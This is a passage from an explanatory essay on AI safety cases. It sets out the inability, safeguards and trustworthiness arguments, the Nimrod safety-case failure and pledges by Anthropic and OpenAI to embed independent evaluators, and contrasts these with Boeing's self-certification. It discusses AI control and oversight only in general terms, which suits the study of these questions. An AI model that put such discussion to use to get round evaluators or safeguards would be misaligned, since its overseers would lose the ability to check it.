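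Joshua Clymer and colleagues described in 2024 how a developer might make the case that an AI system is safe. It could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. The developer could also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Only the argument about good behaviour clearly calls for a deep understanding of the model. Tests can show that a model is weak, and engineers can attack their own safeguards to see whether they hold. But the first argument stops working as models improve, and the second becomes harder to make. A developer of AGI would eventually need to show that the model is trustworthy, and opacity is a greater obstacle to that argument than to the others.

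A safety case is also only as good as the people who write and check it. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had treated it as paperwork, because everyone assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record must be safe.

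Outside evaluators might guard against that. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could in principle watch a model during training, see which tests it failed and learn about incidents before they become public. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since the late 1970s. Even with full access, an evaluator can't read a trillion weights, but can check whether the company has done what it claims.

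Such an evaluator needs to be independent of the company. When Boeing sought approval for the 737 MAX, its own employees did much of the checking on behalf of the American aviation regulator. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, answer to a public agency that can shut down a power station. The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, and an evaluator who objects to a release will need the backing of someone with the authority to stop it.
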